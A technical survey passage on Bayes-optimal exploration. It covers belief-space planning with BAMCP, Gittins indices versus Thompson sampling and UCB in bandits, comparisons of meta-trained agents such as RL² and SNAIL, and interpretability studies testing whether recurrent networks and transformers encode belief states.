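Working backwards was easy with two or three pulls because there were few possible beliefs. The number of beliefs grows with the number of pulls, a difficulty Bellman called "the problem of the expanding grid". If every state of an MDP can lead to every other, each step multiplies the number of possible state sequences by the number of states, |S|. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives |S|^t as the number of hyperstates reachable at horizon t. A lookahead planner also has to consider every action at every step.

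These figures count different orders of the same events separately, which isn't always necessary. Duff and Barto introduce the problem with a decision-maker who has twenty flips to divide between two coins. Each flip has four possible forms (either coin, heads or tails), so there are about 1.1 trillion histories. But only the number of flips of each form matters, and twenty flips can produce 1,771 combinations of those numbers, so a computer can solve the problem exactly in an instant.

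Counting helps much less as the number of unknowns grows. Ten arms and 100 pulls give more than 10²¹ possible combinations of counts. In a fully connected MDP with five states and two actions, the belief needs 50 counts in addition to the environment's state. If the prior links the unknowns, so that a reward in one place makes rewards elsewhere more likely, counts may not be enough to summarise the belief.

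*Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) points out that the BAMDP has infinitely many states, but that an agent can still solve it exactly for a limited horizon from its current hyperstate, which is feasible for short problems. For longer ones, Asmuth and Littman describe how much the optimality requirement must be relaxed to make the computation manageable. They state that no efficient method can find exactly Bayes-optimal actions for MDPs and priors in general. Finding actions whose value is always within some small ε of the best is easier but still intractable. An agent can often efficiently choose such actions at all but a limited number of steps, where the limit grows only polynomially with the size of the environment.

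That last guarantee suits an agent that spends a long time in one environment and can tolerate some bad steps. It is less useful for meta-reinforcement learning, where a trial may last only a few dozen steps and all of them could be bad without violating the guarantee. Asmuth and Littman also have to assume that their planner would work well with limited computation if it knew the true MDP, a premise they call "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable". In the worst case, where the environment is like a combination lock, the planner must simulate every possible sequence of actions.

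Planning with a hidden state is intractable in general, but the BAMDP is the special case in which the hidden part is a task that stays fixed. Some BAMDPs, such as bandits with independent arms, are easier to solve.

### Planning by sampling: BAMCP

An agent only needs to find a good action in its current hyperstate, not the value of every hyperstate. Sparse sampling, an early method that exploits this, builds a tree of possible futures and tries each of A actions C times at every node, down to depth d. The size of the tree doesn't depend on the number of states, which helps when there are infinitely many hyperstates, but it grows exponentially with depth. The tree has about (AC)^d nodes, so two actions, ten samples and ten steps give about 10¹³.

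Guez and colleagues proposed Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), a search method that takes much less computation. At each real decision, it runs many four-stage simulations from the current state.

1. The algorithm draws one complete MDP from the current posterior.

2. It simulates a future in that MDP. For every imagined history h it has visited before, it keeps the average return Q(h, a) that followed each action, the number of visits N(h) and the number of times it tried each action, N(h, a). It picks the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)). The second term favours actions that it has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

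3. When the simulation reaches a history that is new to the tree, the algorithm adds it and finishes the run with a simple default policy.

4. It uses the return to update the averages for all the actions taken in the tree.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then observes the real response, updates its posterior and plans again.

BAMCP is fast mostly because it never applies Bayes' rule inside the search. Each simulation uses the same sampled MDP throughout, even when the imagined evidence makes that MDP unlikely. The results are still correct on average because, among the simulations that pass through a given imagined history, the sampled tasks appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Training samples are Bayes-filtered for the same reason.

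Each simulation takes place in one sampled task, but the choice of action in the tree depends only on averages over many sampled tasks, not on which task is current. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which builds on BAMCP, uses this independence between the action and the sampled task to prove that the sampled tasks at each node follow the true posterior.

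Sampling only the parts of the MDP that a simulation visits reduces computation further. If the transition probabilities in different states are independent under the posterior, a 50-step simulation needs at most 50 sets of them, however large the world is. This let Guez and colleagues plan in an infinite grid with correlated reward locations, which almost no earlier Bayesian method could do.

They proved that BAMCP's estimate of the value at the root converges to the Bayes-optimal value, to within a chosen numerical precision, as the number of simulations grows. They also confirmed convergence on bandit problems, whose exact solutions they could compute. On standard benchmarks they had no exact solution, so they could compare BAMCP only with other approximations. In a maze task with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, BAMCP earned an average total reward of 965. The three other Bayesian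 algorithms they ran under the same limit earned 671, 241 and 185. The score of 241 was for Asmuth and Littman's algorithm, which has the near-optimality guarantee described above. On a simpler problem called Double-loop, BAMCP's lead was negligible, at 387.6 to 386. BAMCP was the best of the planners tested, but these results don't show how far it was from the optimum in the maze.

### What meta-training trades for the cost of planning

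BAMCP runs a new search before each real action, and Guez and colleagues used between 10 and 10,000 simulations per search. A meta-trained agent amortises this computation by moving it into training. Once training has fixed the weights, choosing an action takes one pass through the network, whether or not the situation requires subtle exploration. Doing the computation in advance makes sense when the agent will face many tasks from the same distribution or has to act quickly.

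Meta-training also requires less explicit knowledge of the task distribution. RL² needs only sampled tasks, whereas a planner needs a prior it can update, or at least a way to sample from the posterior after any history. According to You and Kurniawati, classical Bayesian planners scale poorly and require the designer to know the structural form of the transitions and rewards.

In return, the agent loses flexibility. If a designer changes the prior, BAMCP can use the new one at the next decision, whereas RL² requires more training. A planner can also reduce its error on a close decision by running more simulations. A standard RL² network has no such option, so any error that remains after training in its response to a history will recur whenever that history does.

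Duff was already experimenting with this exchange. His dissertation kept the full Bayesian formulation but replaced exact solution with simulation and trainable approximations. One of his methods, which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes, represents the policy as a finite-state controller, a graph in which each node is a memory state with an action attached and each observation selects the edge to the next node. Duff improved the controller by gradient steps on its expected return under the prior. An RL² agent is also a state machine tuned by gradients to a distribution of tasks, but it uses a neural network instead of a graph. Duff's method was practical only in small domains, because good performance in larger ones often requires far more memory states than a graph can list individually.

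Planning can also be part of training. De Vries and colleagues use a sampling-based planner to give the network better data and targets to learn from. In their tests on function optimisation and a gridworld with uncertain rewards, a larger planning budget made training more efficient in both the number of interactions and running time.

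## Bandit agents compared with Gittins indices and Thompson sampling

Bandits became the standard test of meta-trained agents because researchers often know the best possible score, which is rare in other decision problems. The Gittins index policy is Bayes-optimal for bandits with independent arms under certain conditions, and a computer can solve small bandits exactly. Several well-known comparisons don't meet those conditions, which affects how much their results prove.

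### The Gittins index

John Gittins showed in the 1970s how to solve a bandit with many arms by solving a separate problem for each arm. Suppose an agent has only one arm, which it can pull as often as it likes before stopping for good. The arm's Gittins index is the highest discounted reward per discounted pull that any stopping rule can achieve:

G(b) = max_{τ≥1} E[ Σ_{t=0}^{τ−1} γ^t r_t | b ] / E[ Σ_{t=0}^{τ−1} γ^t | b ].

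Here b is the belief about the arm, r_t is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and τ is the number of pulls before stopping. The stopping rule can depend on the rewards seen so far but not on future ones.

The index is also a break-even payoff, meaning that the agent would be indifferent between this arm and one that gave a known reward equal to the index on every pull. In the earlier two-pull example, which has a uniform prior and no discounting, the best rule is to pull once and pull again only after a win. This gives an expected reward of 1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 5/6 from an expected 3/2 pulls. The ratio is 5/9, the break-even payoff found above.

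An untried arm is worth more when the number of pulls is unlimited. Pulling until the first loss achieves a ratio of 0.68 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 0.79 at 0.99. The best rules allow some losses, which raises the index to about 0.70 and 0.87. These values exceed the arm's expected payoff of 0.5 because the agent can keep a good arm and drop a bad one.

Gittins's theorem says that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if:

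- the arms are independent under the prior;
- the agent pulls one arm at a time, and only that arm's state changes;
- each step discounts reward by the same factor γ, and the process never ends.

Under these conditions, an arm's index doesn't change while other arms are pulled, because the belief about the arm stays the same and the delay multiplies all of its future rewards by the same factor. This argument fails when there is a deadline, because every pull of one arm leaves less time to benefit from exploring another. It also fails when arms are correlated, because pulling one changes the belief about the others. When unpulled arms can change by themselves, the problem is called a restless bandit. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) notes that the Gittins policy is no longer optimal for restless bandits and that researchers often use a related rule, the Whittle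 index.

For arms that pay 0 or 1, an arm's Gittins index depends only on its numbers of pulls and wins. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes published tables where an agent can look up the index, and says the method applies only to discounted reward.

### Thompson sampling and upper-confidence bounds

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one task from the posterior and pulls the arm that is best in that task. It therefore chooses each arm with the posterior probability that this arm is the best one. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule instead adds a bonus to each arm's estimated payoff and pulls the arm with the highest total. In the version that Duan and colleagues used, the total for arm i at step t is

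μ̂_i + c √(2 log t / n_i),

where μ̂_i is the estimated payoff, n_i is the number of times the agent has pulled the arm, and c sets the size of the bonus.

Theorists usually judge such rules by regret, the expected reward lost by not pulling the best arm every time. For both rules, regret is guaranteed to grow slowly over long runs, but neither rule is Bayes-optimal in general for a given prior and trial length.

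The earlier choice between an arm with a uniform prior (arm A) and one known to pay 0.55 (arm B) shows why. The chance that A's success rate exceeds 0.55 is 0.45, so Thompson sampling pulls A with probability 0.45. It does so even on the last pull, when the information can no longer be used. Over two pulls it earns 1.074 on average, less than the 1.10 from always pulling B and the 1.108 from the Bayes-optimal policy.

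UCB also doesn't account for the deadline. Its exploration bonus grows with log t, so the bonus for a neglected arm is largest at the end of the trial, when exploring that arm is least useful.

Beating these rules in a short trial is therefore a modest achievement. *Meta-Learning of Exploration/Exploitation Strategies* (2012) did so by searching a set of candidate strategies for the one that performed best on average. The resulting strategies significantly outperformed several carefully tuned UCB rules on arms with rewards of 0 or 1, when the number of arms and pulls was known beforehand.

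*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a greedy rule that pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest (wins + α)/(pulls + β). Larger α and β make the agent slower to abandon an arm after a few losses. This reduces reward somewhat early on, but the risk of settling permanently on a worse arm falls exponentially. With tuned settings, the rule matched or beat Thompson sampling and an approximate Gittins method across the paper's experiments.

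### The first results for RL²

Duan and colleagues trained RL² agents on bandits whose arms gave a reward of 0 or 1, with each success rate drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins policy the true prior, and tuned the settings of every hand-designed rule separately for each combination of number of arms and number of pulls. The table shows average total reward over 1,000 bandits. The greedy rule always pulls the arm with the highest estimated reward.

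| Pulls | Arms | Greedy | Thompson | UCB | Gittins | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
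| 500 | 10 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With ten pulls, RL² had the highest score or tied for it. But the greedy rule did as well as the Gittins policy in these settings, so they are a weak test of an agent's ability to explore. The 100-pull results are better evidence, because the greedy rule did much worse there while RL² scored close to the Gittins policy or slightly above it.

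With 500 pulls, RL² scored below the Gittins policy for every number of arms tested. The largest gap, with 50 arms, was 24.8, or about 5% of the Gittins score. The relative gap in regret is much wider, because an agent that knew all 50 success rates would average about 490, which puts regret at about 51 for RL² and about 27 for the Gittins policy.

To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins policy's choices, and it performed as well as that policy. The network could therefore represent a much better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, so they concluded that the outer loop was the bottleneck. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports a similar pattern for language models, which did better when trained on a UCB teacher's signals than on reward alone.

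The discount factor may explain some of the gap, because training used a factor of 0.99 while the table shows undiscounted reward. In a 500-pull trial, the last 400 pulls account for 80% of the time but only 36% of the total discount weight. An agent that perfectly maximised the training objective would therefore value exploration less than it should for the highest undiscounted reward. The imitation test doesn't separate this effect from a weakness in the optimiser.

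### Independent, correlated and informative arms

Wang and colleagues first tested bandits with two independent arms, uniform priors and 100 pulls. Their recurrent network had 48 hidden units and trained on 20,000 bandits. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling or UCB but higher than that of the Gittins policy. These results are for the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings. The researchers picked the five using half of the test bandits and reported performance on the other half. This avoids rewarding lucky scores, but the results still describe the most successful training runs rather than typical ones.

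They then correlated the arms so that the two success rates always summed to one. The arms paid with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the "easy" version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the "medium" version, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the "hard" version. A fourth version drew the first arm's rate uniformly. Agents trained on any of these versions did better on correlated arms, and worse on independent arms, than an agent trained on independent arms. The theory predicts this if each agent has adapted to its own task distribution. Agents trained on the medium version also did well on the hard one, whereas those trained on the hard version transferred relatively poorly.

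The correlated bandits test whether an agent uses the structure of its tasks, but they don't test exploration. A win on one arm is as likely as a loss on the other, so both arms give the same evidence. The best policy is to pull the arm that currently looks better, as *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) proves. In the medium version, this policy pulls the worse arm about twice in 100 pulls on average, for a regret of about 1. Wang and colleagues found that their agents performed similarly to Gittins indices, which assume independent arms, but the exact optimum would have been a stricter standard.

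The eleven-armed bandit described earlier does require exploration. Thompson sampling never pulls the informative arm, even with the true prior, because that arm isn't the best in any task it could sample. It searches the other ten arms instead and earns little more than half as much as the trained agent. UCB did even worse in the experiment because it tried every arm once, even after finding the best one.

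In another test, the success rates changed during the trial, quickly in some trials and slowly in others. The agent again had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, and it adjusted its effective learning rate to the speed of change. This version of Thompson sampling assumed the same speed of change in every trial, so some of the agent's advantage may come from that incorrect prior.

### Later agents

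*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) introduced SNAIL, an attention-based agent, and tested it on the same bandits. SNAIL narrowed the largest gap only slightly, scoring 442.6 with 50 arms and 500 pulls, compared with 438.9 for RL² and 463.7 for the Gittins policy. At 1,000 pulls, SNAIL scored 889.8, compared with 847.4 for a recurrent agent and 944.1 for the Gittins policy, so attention helped more in the longer trial but still left a substantial gap.

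*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* reports that standard RL² and a version with an added prediction objective both approached the Bayes-optimal return on two-armed bandits. On a harder bandit with an informative arm, only the version with the added objective learned the optimal policy.

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested transformers on linear bandits, in which each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its 32 known features, with unknown weights. The transformers performed about as well as Thompson sampling and a linear version of UCB, and sometimes better. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) measured the regret of state-space models, which compress the past into a recurrent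 state, against the exact Bayesian predictor at every step. Its main task was regression, however, where the network makes predictions but does not choose what to observe.

Another approach is to train a network only to predict rewards and let a hand-written rule choose the arms. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) runs Thompson sampling on a trained transformer in a two-armed bandit with normally distributed rewards. Generating many future rewards for each arm, instead of only the next one, reduced regret by up to 60%, because a single predicted reward combines uncertainty about the arm's average payoff with noise in individual rewards, and Thompson sampling should depend only on the uncertainty about the average.

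The early gap has therefore mostly closed for two arms, but these newer comparisons don't show whether an agent trained on reward alone would now match the Gittins policy with 50 arms and 500 pulls.

### Choosing the right yardstick

Duan and colleagues describe the Gittins policy as optimal for discounted reward over an infinite horizon, while Wang and colleagues call it optimal for a finite one. The theorem supports only the first description. With a discount factor of 0.95, 36% (0.95²⁰) of the total weight in the index calculation falls on steps after the 20th, which never happen in a 20-pull trial.

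The Gittins policy is optimal for an infinite discounted horizon, but the best action can differ when few pulls remain. Suppose a known arm pays 0.6 and two pulls remain. At a discount factor of 0.95, an untried arm with a uniform prior has an index above 0.7, so the Gittins policy tries it first and has an expected total reward of at most 1.133. Pulling the known arm twice gives 1.2. A meta-trained agent can beat the Gittins policy in short trials by exploiting sooner, as the SNAIL paper points out. It can't beat the Bayes-optimal policy for the trial's actual length, except by luck in the test sample.

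The benchmark should use the same prior, trial length and discounting as the agent's task. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last pull, can compute such a benchmark when the number of possible beliefs is manageable. Ten pulls of five arms produce only 184,756 combinations of wins and losses. The two-armed, 100-pull bandit of Wang and colleagues has about 4.6 million, which a computer can still handle easily. Five arms and 100 pulls produce about 47 trillion, so an approximate Gittins policy is a sensible substitute in that case.

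Random error also matters when comparing policies, because good ones often earn nearly the same reward. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (2016) calculates returns by dynamic programming for two-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. For its other bandits, it uses 160,000 simulated runs and tests every policy on arms with the same success rates. With 160,000 runs, the random error is about one-thirteenth of what it would be with 1,000.

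### Equal reward from different policies

Comparing only average reward gives limited information about an agent, even when the exact optimum is known. In the two-pull example, always pulling B earns 99.2% of the Bayes-optimal return without exploring.

Dynamic programming also allows a comparison choice by choice, because it gives the expected total reward from each action after any history, assuming optimal play afterwards. The shortfall of a choice is the difference between the best of these totals and the total for the chosen action. If several arms tie for best, choosing any of them has zero shortfall. The expected shortfalls over a trial add up to the agent's whole shortfall in return. For Thompson sampling in the two-pull example, this is 0.035, and 87% of it comes from the last pull. The rule's main fault here is therefore exploring when no time remains, which the average reward alone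 wouldn't show.

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between policies with similar rewards. They studied the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns from labelled histories to predict the best arm. Under log-loss, the ideal DPT outputs the posterior probability that each arm is best. Sampling an action from that output is Thompson sampling, so even perfect training would not make this agent Bayes-optimal for reward.

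One test changed histories in ways that a Bayesian agent should ignore, either by sorting the rewards in ascending order while keeping each reward with its arm, or by replacing an arm's rewards with others that had the same average. The trained transformers' action probabilities changed systematically in every setting. A network designed to ignore order passed the sorting test but failed the replacement test.

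These failures rule out exact Thompson sampling, but each test used 5,000 bandits, enough to detect very small deviations. Perfectly sorted rewards are also extremely rare in training, so errors on them barely affect the training loss.

The other test used the martingale property, which means that a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. In the two-arm example, the probability that A is best starts at 0.45. Pulling A raises it to 0.6975 after a win and lowers it to 0.2025 after a loss. Each result has probability 1/2, so the average is still 0.45. Chen and colleagues let transformers generate their own future actions and rewards, then checked whether the average action probabilities stayed the same. They tested two extended versions of DPT, and both failed in nearly every setting.

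One of these versions, DPT′, learns to predict the best arm and that arm's reward. The test is unfair to DPT′ because its predicted rewards are too high to treat as ordinary observations. In the example, A's average reward is 0.775 in the tasks where it is the best arm, compared with 0.5 overall. Feeding such rewards back would raise the probability that a perfect predictor assigns to A from 0.45 to about 0.51 after one step.

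The result for the other version, GDPT, is more convincing. GDPT learns to continue records of Thompson sampling, so the rewards it generates should follow the posterior predictive distribution. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, its regret closely tracked Thompson sampling's, but GDPT failed both tests.

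## Whether the network's memory holds a belief state

GDPT earned almost the same reward as Thompson sampling but responded to histories differently, so high reward is weak evidence about what a network stores in memory. Researchers have therefore compared the internal states of trained networks with the belief states of ideal Bayesian agents, first in recurrent networks and later in transformers.

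### What an optimal predictor must remember

A recurrent network has access to the past only through its memory. If two histories leave the memory in the same state, the network will treat them alike from then on. An optimal predictor's memory can therefore be in the same state after two histories only if the correct forecasts agree after every possible continuation.

Two histories that give the same forecast for the next observation may still need different memory states. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the forecast for heads is 1/2 after one head and one tail, and also after two heads and two tails. Another head should raise the forecast to 3/5 in the first case but only to 4/7 in the second, so the memory has to distinguish the two histories. An optimal memory is therefore a sufficient statistic for predicting the rest of the run. The forecast alone is enough only just before the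 last toss, when there are no later tosses to predict.

Ortega and colleagues drew the smallest machine that meets this requirement for coin tosses, the counting machine described earlier. Different orders of the same tosses lead to the same state, as when head-tail and tail-head both lead to (1, 1), so the diagram forms a triangular lattice. When they plotted the memory of their trained coin predictor along its two main directions of variation, the points formed a very similar lattice.

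The training loss depends only on the forecasts, so a network could keep head-tail and tail-head in separate states without increasing its loss, provided that it made the same forecasts from both. Ortega and colleagues report that trained memories are often not minimal, and that runs with different starting weights can produce different state machines. Even a perfect predictor may therefore store more than a belief state, and the theory does not specify how it encodes what it stores.

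### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues made the most thorough comparison for memory-based meta-learners. They used the ten prediction tasks described earlier and added four two-armed bandits, two with rewards of 0 or 1 and two with Gaussian rewards. They again trained ten networks per task on 20-step runs.

An LSTM layer carries two vectors from step to step, so the memory was 64 numbers in the prediction networks and 512 in the larger bandit agents. In principle, three units per layer would have been enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks trained more slowly and less smoothly. The networks in the main experiments therefore had plenty of room for redundant information.

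On the coin with a uniform prior, training reduced the network's KL divergence from the Bayesian forecasts, summed over a run, from 3.18 nats to 0.006. Always forecasting 50:50 would give about 2.7. Across the ten prediction tasks, the median divergence after training ranged from 0.001 to 0.066. The networks also kept working when Mikulik and colleagues extended the runs from 20 steps to 30.

To track the convergence described earlier, they measured the distance between every pair of networks at intervals during training, as well as each network's distance from the Bayesian solution. They plotted these distances approximately on a two-dimensional map. They took the networks' shared end point as confirmation that Bayes-optimal behaviour is a fixed point of training, at least on tasks this small.

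In the bandits, training reduced the gap in reward between the network and the benchmark from 0.083–0.415 to 0.002–0.010. The paper's formula adds up rewards over the trial, but these values make sense only as averages per pull. In the bandit with uniform priors, the reported gap for untrained agents is 0.109. An agent that pulls at random wins 10 times in 20 on average, while one that keeps its first arm if the first pull wins, and otherwise switches for good, wins 11.6 times. An untrained agent that pulls roughly at random would therefore trail the benchmark by at least 1.6 wins over a whole trial. Read as an average per pull, the trained agent's gap of 0.005 in this bandit amounts to about 0.1 wins per trial.

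The bandit benchmark isn't exactly Bayes-optimal either. Mikulik and colleagues define the optimal action by working backwards from step 20 with a discount factor of 0.95, which is correct for their task. They then substitute Gittins indices to save computation, but the Gittins policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the process never ends. They cite a paper on another subject for their method, so it's unclear whether they adjusted the indices for the 20-step limit. The substitution was unnecessary for the two bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, because 20 pulls can produce only 10,626 combinations of wins and losses on the two arms.

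The measure is also an absolute difference, so it doesn't indicate which agent earned more, and a network that beat the benchmark would count as a mismatch. The small gaps still show that the networks earned about as much as a very strong policy.

### Translating one machine's states into the other's

Mikulik and colleagues next tested for simulation, in which every state of one machine has a matching state in the other. Exact matching is impractical with continuous states, so they tested for approximate matching. They gave the network and the Bayesian agent the same inputs and recorded the states of both. In the bandit tasks, the trained network chose the actions, and the Bayesian agent received the resulting history.

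The researchers reduced the network's state to its main directions of variation, keeping one for each number in the Bayesian state (two to four). After training, these directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance. A separate small network, the translator, then learned from 500 runs to convert one agent's states into the other's, and was tested on another 500.

Each translation received two scores. The state score is the mean squared error between the translated state and the other machine's actual state, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. The output score compares the other machine's output, when it is put in the translated state, with the original machine's output. The table gives medians over ten networks for five of the prediction tasks, in nats per run. Its last two columns are output scores after training.

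| Task | Divergence from Bayesian forecasts, untrained | Same, trained | Network's state placed in Bayesian predictor | Bayesian state placed in network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform prior | 3.18 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin, prior favouring tails | 6.08 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
| Three-sided die, uniform prior | 3.76 | 0.005 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| Gaussian with low noise | 25.3 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.746 |
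| Exponential, second prior | 241 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.601 |

When the Bayesian predictor started from a state translated from the network's memory, it reproduced the network's forecasts almost exactly in nine of the ten tasks. The exception was the other exponential task, where it scored 0.84.

The reverse direction worked less well. In the coin, die and Gaussian tasks, its output scores were 10 to almost 700 times as large as those in the forward direction. Some were still small in absolute terms. For example, the uniform coin's score was 0.030, about 1% of the divergence of a constant 50:50 forecast.

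The evidence from the bandit tasks was weaker. With a translated Bayesian state in its memory, the trained network's reward differed from the Bayesian agent's by 0.104 per pull in the bandit with uniform priors. In the Gaussian bandit with the wider prior, the difference was 0.430, about the same as the 0.415 for an untrained network. The difference was small in only one of the four bandits (0.008), and there an untrained network's difference was 0.005. The paper's claim of a shared computational structure is therefore much better supported for prediction than for action.

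Mikulik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to memories that aren't minimal. If the order of the tosses affects the network's state, the translator has to output a single network state for each pair of counts. Under squared error, the best output is the average of the possible states, which may be a state that the network never enters.

The method may also contribute. It places a Bayesian state in the network by setting the few main directions from the translation and fixing all the others at their average values. This fixes up to 508 of the 512 directions in a bandit agent, and the agent's choice of action may depend on some of them. Feeding a network the same tosses in different orders and comparing the resulting states would be a more direct check for a non-minimal memory.

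### Why untrained networks also score well

Translating an untrained bandit agent's state into the Bayesian state gave errors between 0.028 and 0.119. After training, the errors were between 0.023 and 0.099, though in one bandit the error rose from 0.028 to 0.040. By this measure, untrained agents contained nearly as good a belief state as trained ones.

Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to produce a different sequence of memory states for each history, so its state preserves the inputs almost perfectly. A flexible translator can then work out the counts from that state. The belief can be recovered this way, but the translator computes it, as it would from a full list of tosses.

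In the prediction tasks, training improved the state scores more clearly, from 0.343 to 0.031 for the uniform coin. The output scores improved too, but a network that stored every toss could also score well when its state is placed in the Bayesian predictor. If the translator recovers the right counts from that state, the Bayesian predictor will make the right forecasts, and the score will be good whenever the network's own forecasts are also right. Placing the Bayesian predictor's state in the network is a stricter test, because it can succeed only if a belief state is enough to determine what the network does.

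### Replacing the memory with the answer

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested RL² without reading its hidden states. They hypothesized that the recurrent layer computes a belief about the current task and the output layer chooses actions from that belief. They built a comparison agent, RL¹, reset its memory between episodes, and told it which task it was in from the second episode on. If the useful content of RL²'s memory is a belief about the task, the two agents should perform alike.

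They tried this in two environments with two tasks each. In the first, one of two arms always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0, and a trial had ten pulls. Both agents chose at random once and then kept pulling the rewarding arm, for an average total reward of 9.5 per trial. In the second, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it in the first episode and walked straight to it in the second.

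Alver and Precup concluded that the memory acts as a belief state. But in both environments, the first episode identifies the task with certainty, so the memory needs to carry only one bit into the next episode. RL² could store that bit as a belief about the task or as a record of its first action and reward, and it would behave the same either way. The experiment therefore shows that the memory carries the task's identity, but it doesn't test whether the agent can represent an uncertain belief, such as 70:30. A better test would use arms that give a reward with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and would give RL¹ the exact posterior at each step instead of the task's label.

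### Belief geometry in transformers

The theoretical argument is weaker for transformers, because they can look back at earlier inputs and do not have to compress them into one state. Still, there is evidence that trained transformers compute something like a belief at each position.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict symbols from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and influences each symbol. One of these models, Mess3, has three hidden states, each with a matching symbol. At each step, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 and emits its matching symbol with probability 0.85.

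An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state. If it starts with equal probabilities, seeing A makes state A 85% likely. If B follows, the probabilities become 59% for B, 36% for A and 5% for C. Seeing B first and then A would swap the figures for A and B, so the order of observations matters and counts aren't enough, unlike with coins. Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in Mess3 form a fractal inside it.

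Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in the transformer's residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to predict the three belief probabilities from the vector's 64 numbers, and the predictions closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

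A second process repeatedly generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts further ahead. The transformer distinguished these beliefs. Distances between its representations matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The pattern appeared only when the regression used all the layers together, because no single layer contained the full belief.

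Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process optimally without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, even though ordinary training produced one here.

These beliefs concern a hidden state that keeps changing within one process, not a task that stays fixed for a whole run. Mathematically, a task distribution is a special case in which part of the hidden state never changes. Shai and colleagues expect similar geometry in that case but didn't test it.

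### Decoding a belief and changing it

A successful decoder shows that an outside observer can calculate the belief from the network's state, but this may also be true of a random network. Two-way simulation also requires equal beliefs to correspond to equal network states. Neither decoding nor matching states along recorded runs identifies the activity that produces the output. To find that activity, researchers have to change the supposed belief inside the network and check whether the forecast changes as Bayes' rule requires. Mikulik and colleagues did a simple version of this when they placed Bayesian states in their networks.

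In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran this test on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. They fitted an ordinary linear regression, which decoded the belief almost perfectly. But when they shifted the network's activity along the directions the regression had found, so that the decoded belief moved to a chosen target, the network's forecasts barely changed.

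The problem was in the regression, not the network. Ordinary regression weights each independent direction of the network's activity by its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. Suppose a strongly varying direction has covariance 1 and variance 5, while a nearly constant one has covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Their weights are 0.2 and 10, so the decoder points almost entirely along the nearly constant direction, even if the network ignores it. In the Mess3 transformer, one direction with almost no variance accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight.

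Ridge regression adds a penalty that keeps such weights small. With the penalty chosen to make interventions work best, steering moved the forecasts close to the correct ones, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.214 for ordinary regression. A third method, which searches directly for the directions that best steer the output, also reached about 0.002.

Emneby and colleagues therefore strengthen the case that the transformer uses something like a belief, but cast doubt on how exact it is. The ridge decoder's error was about 40 times that of ordinary regression, and the triangle it recovered was visibly distorted. The nearly perfect fractal recovered by ordinary regression came from directions with little effect on the output. Testing on held-out data wouldn't have exposed this problem, because ordinary regression decoded the belief better there too.

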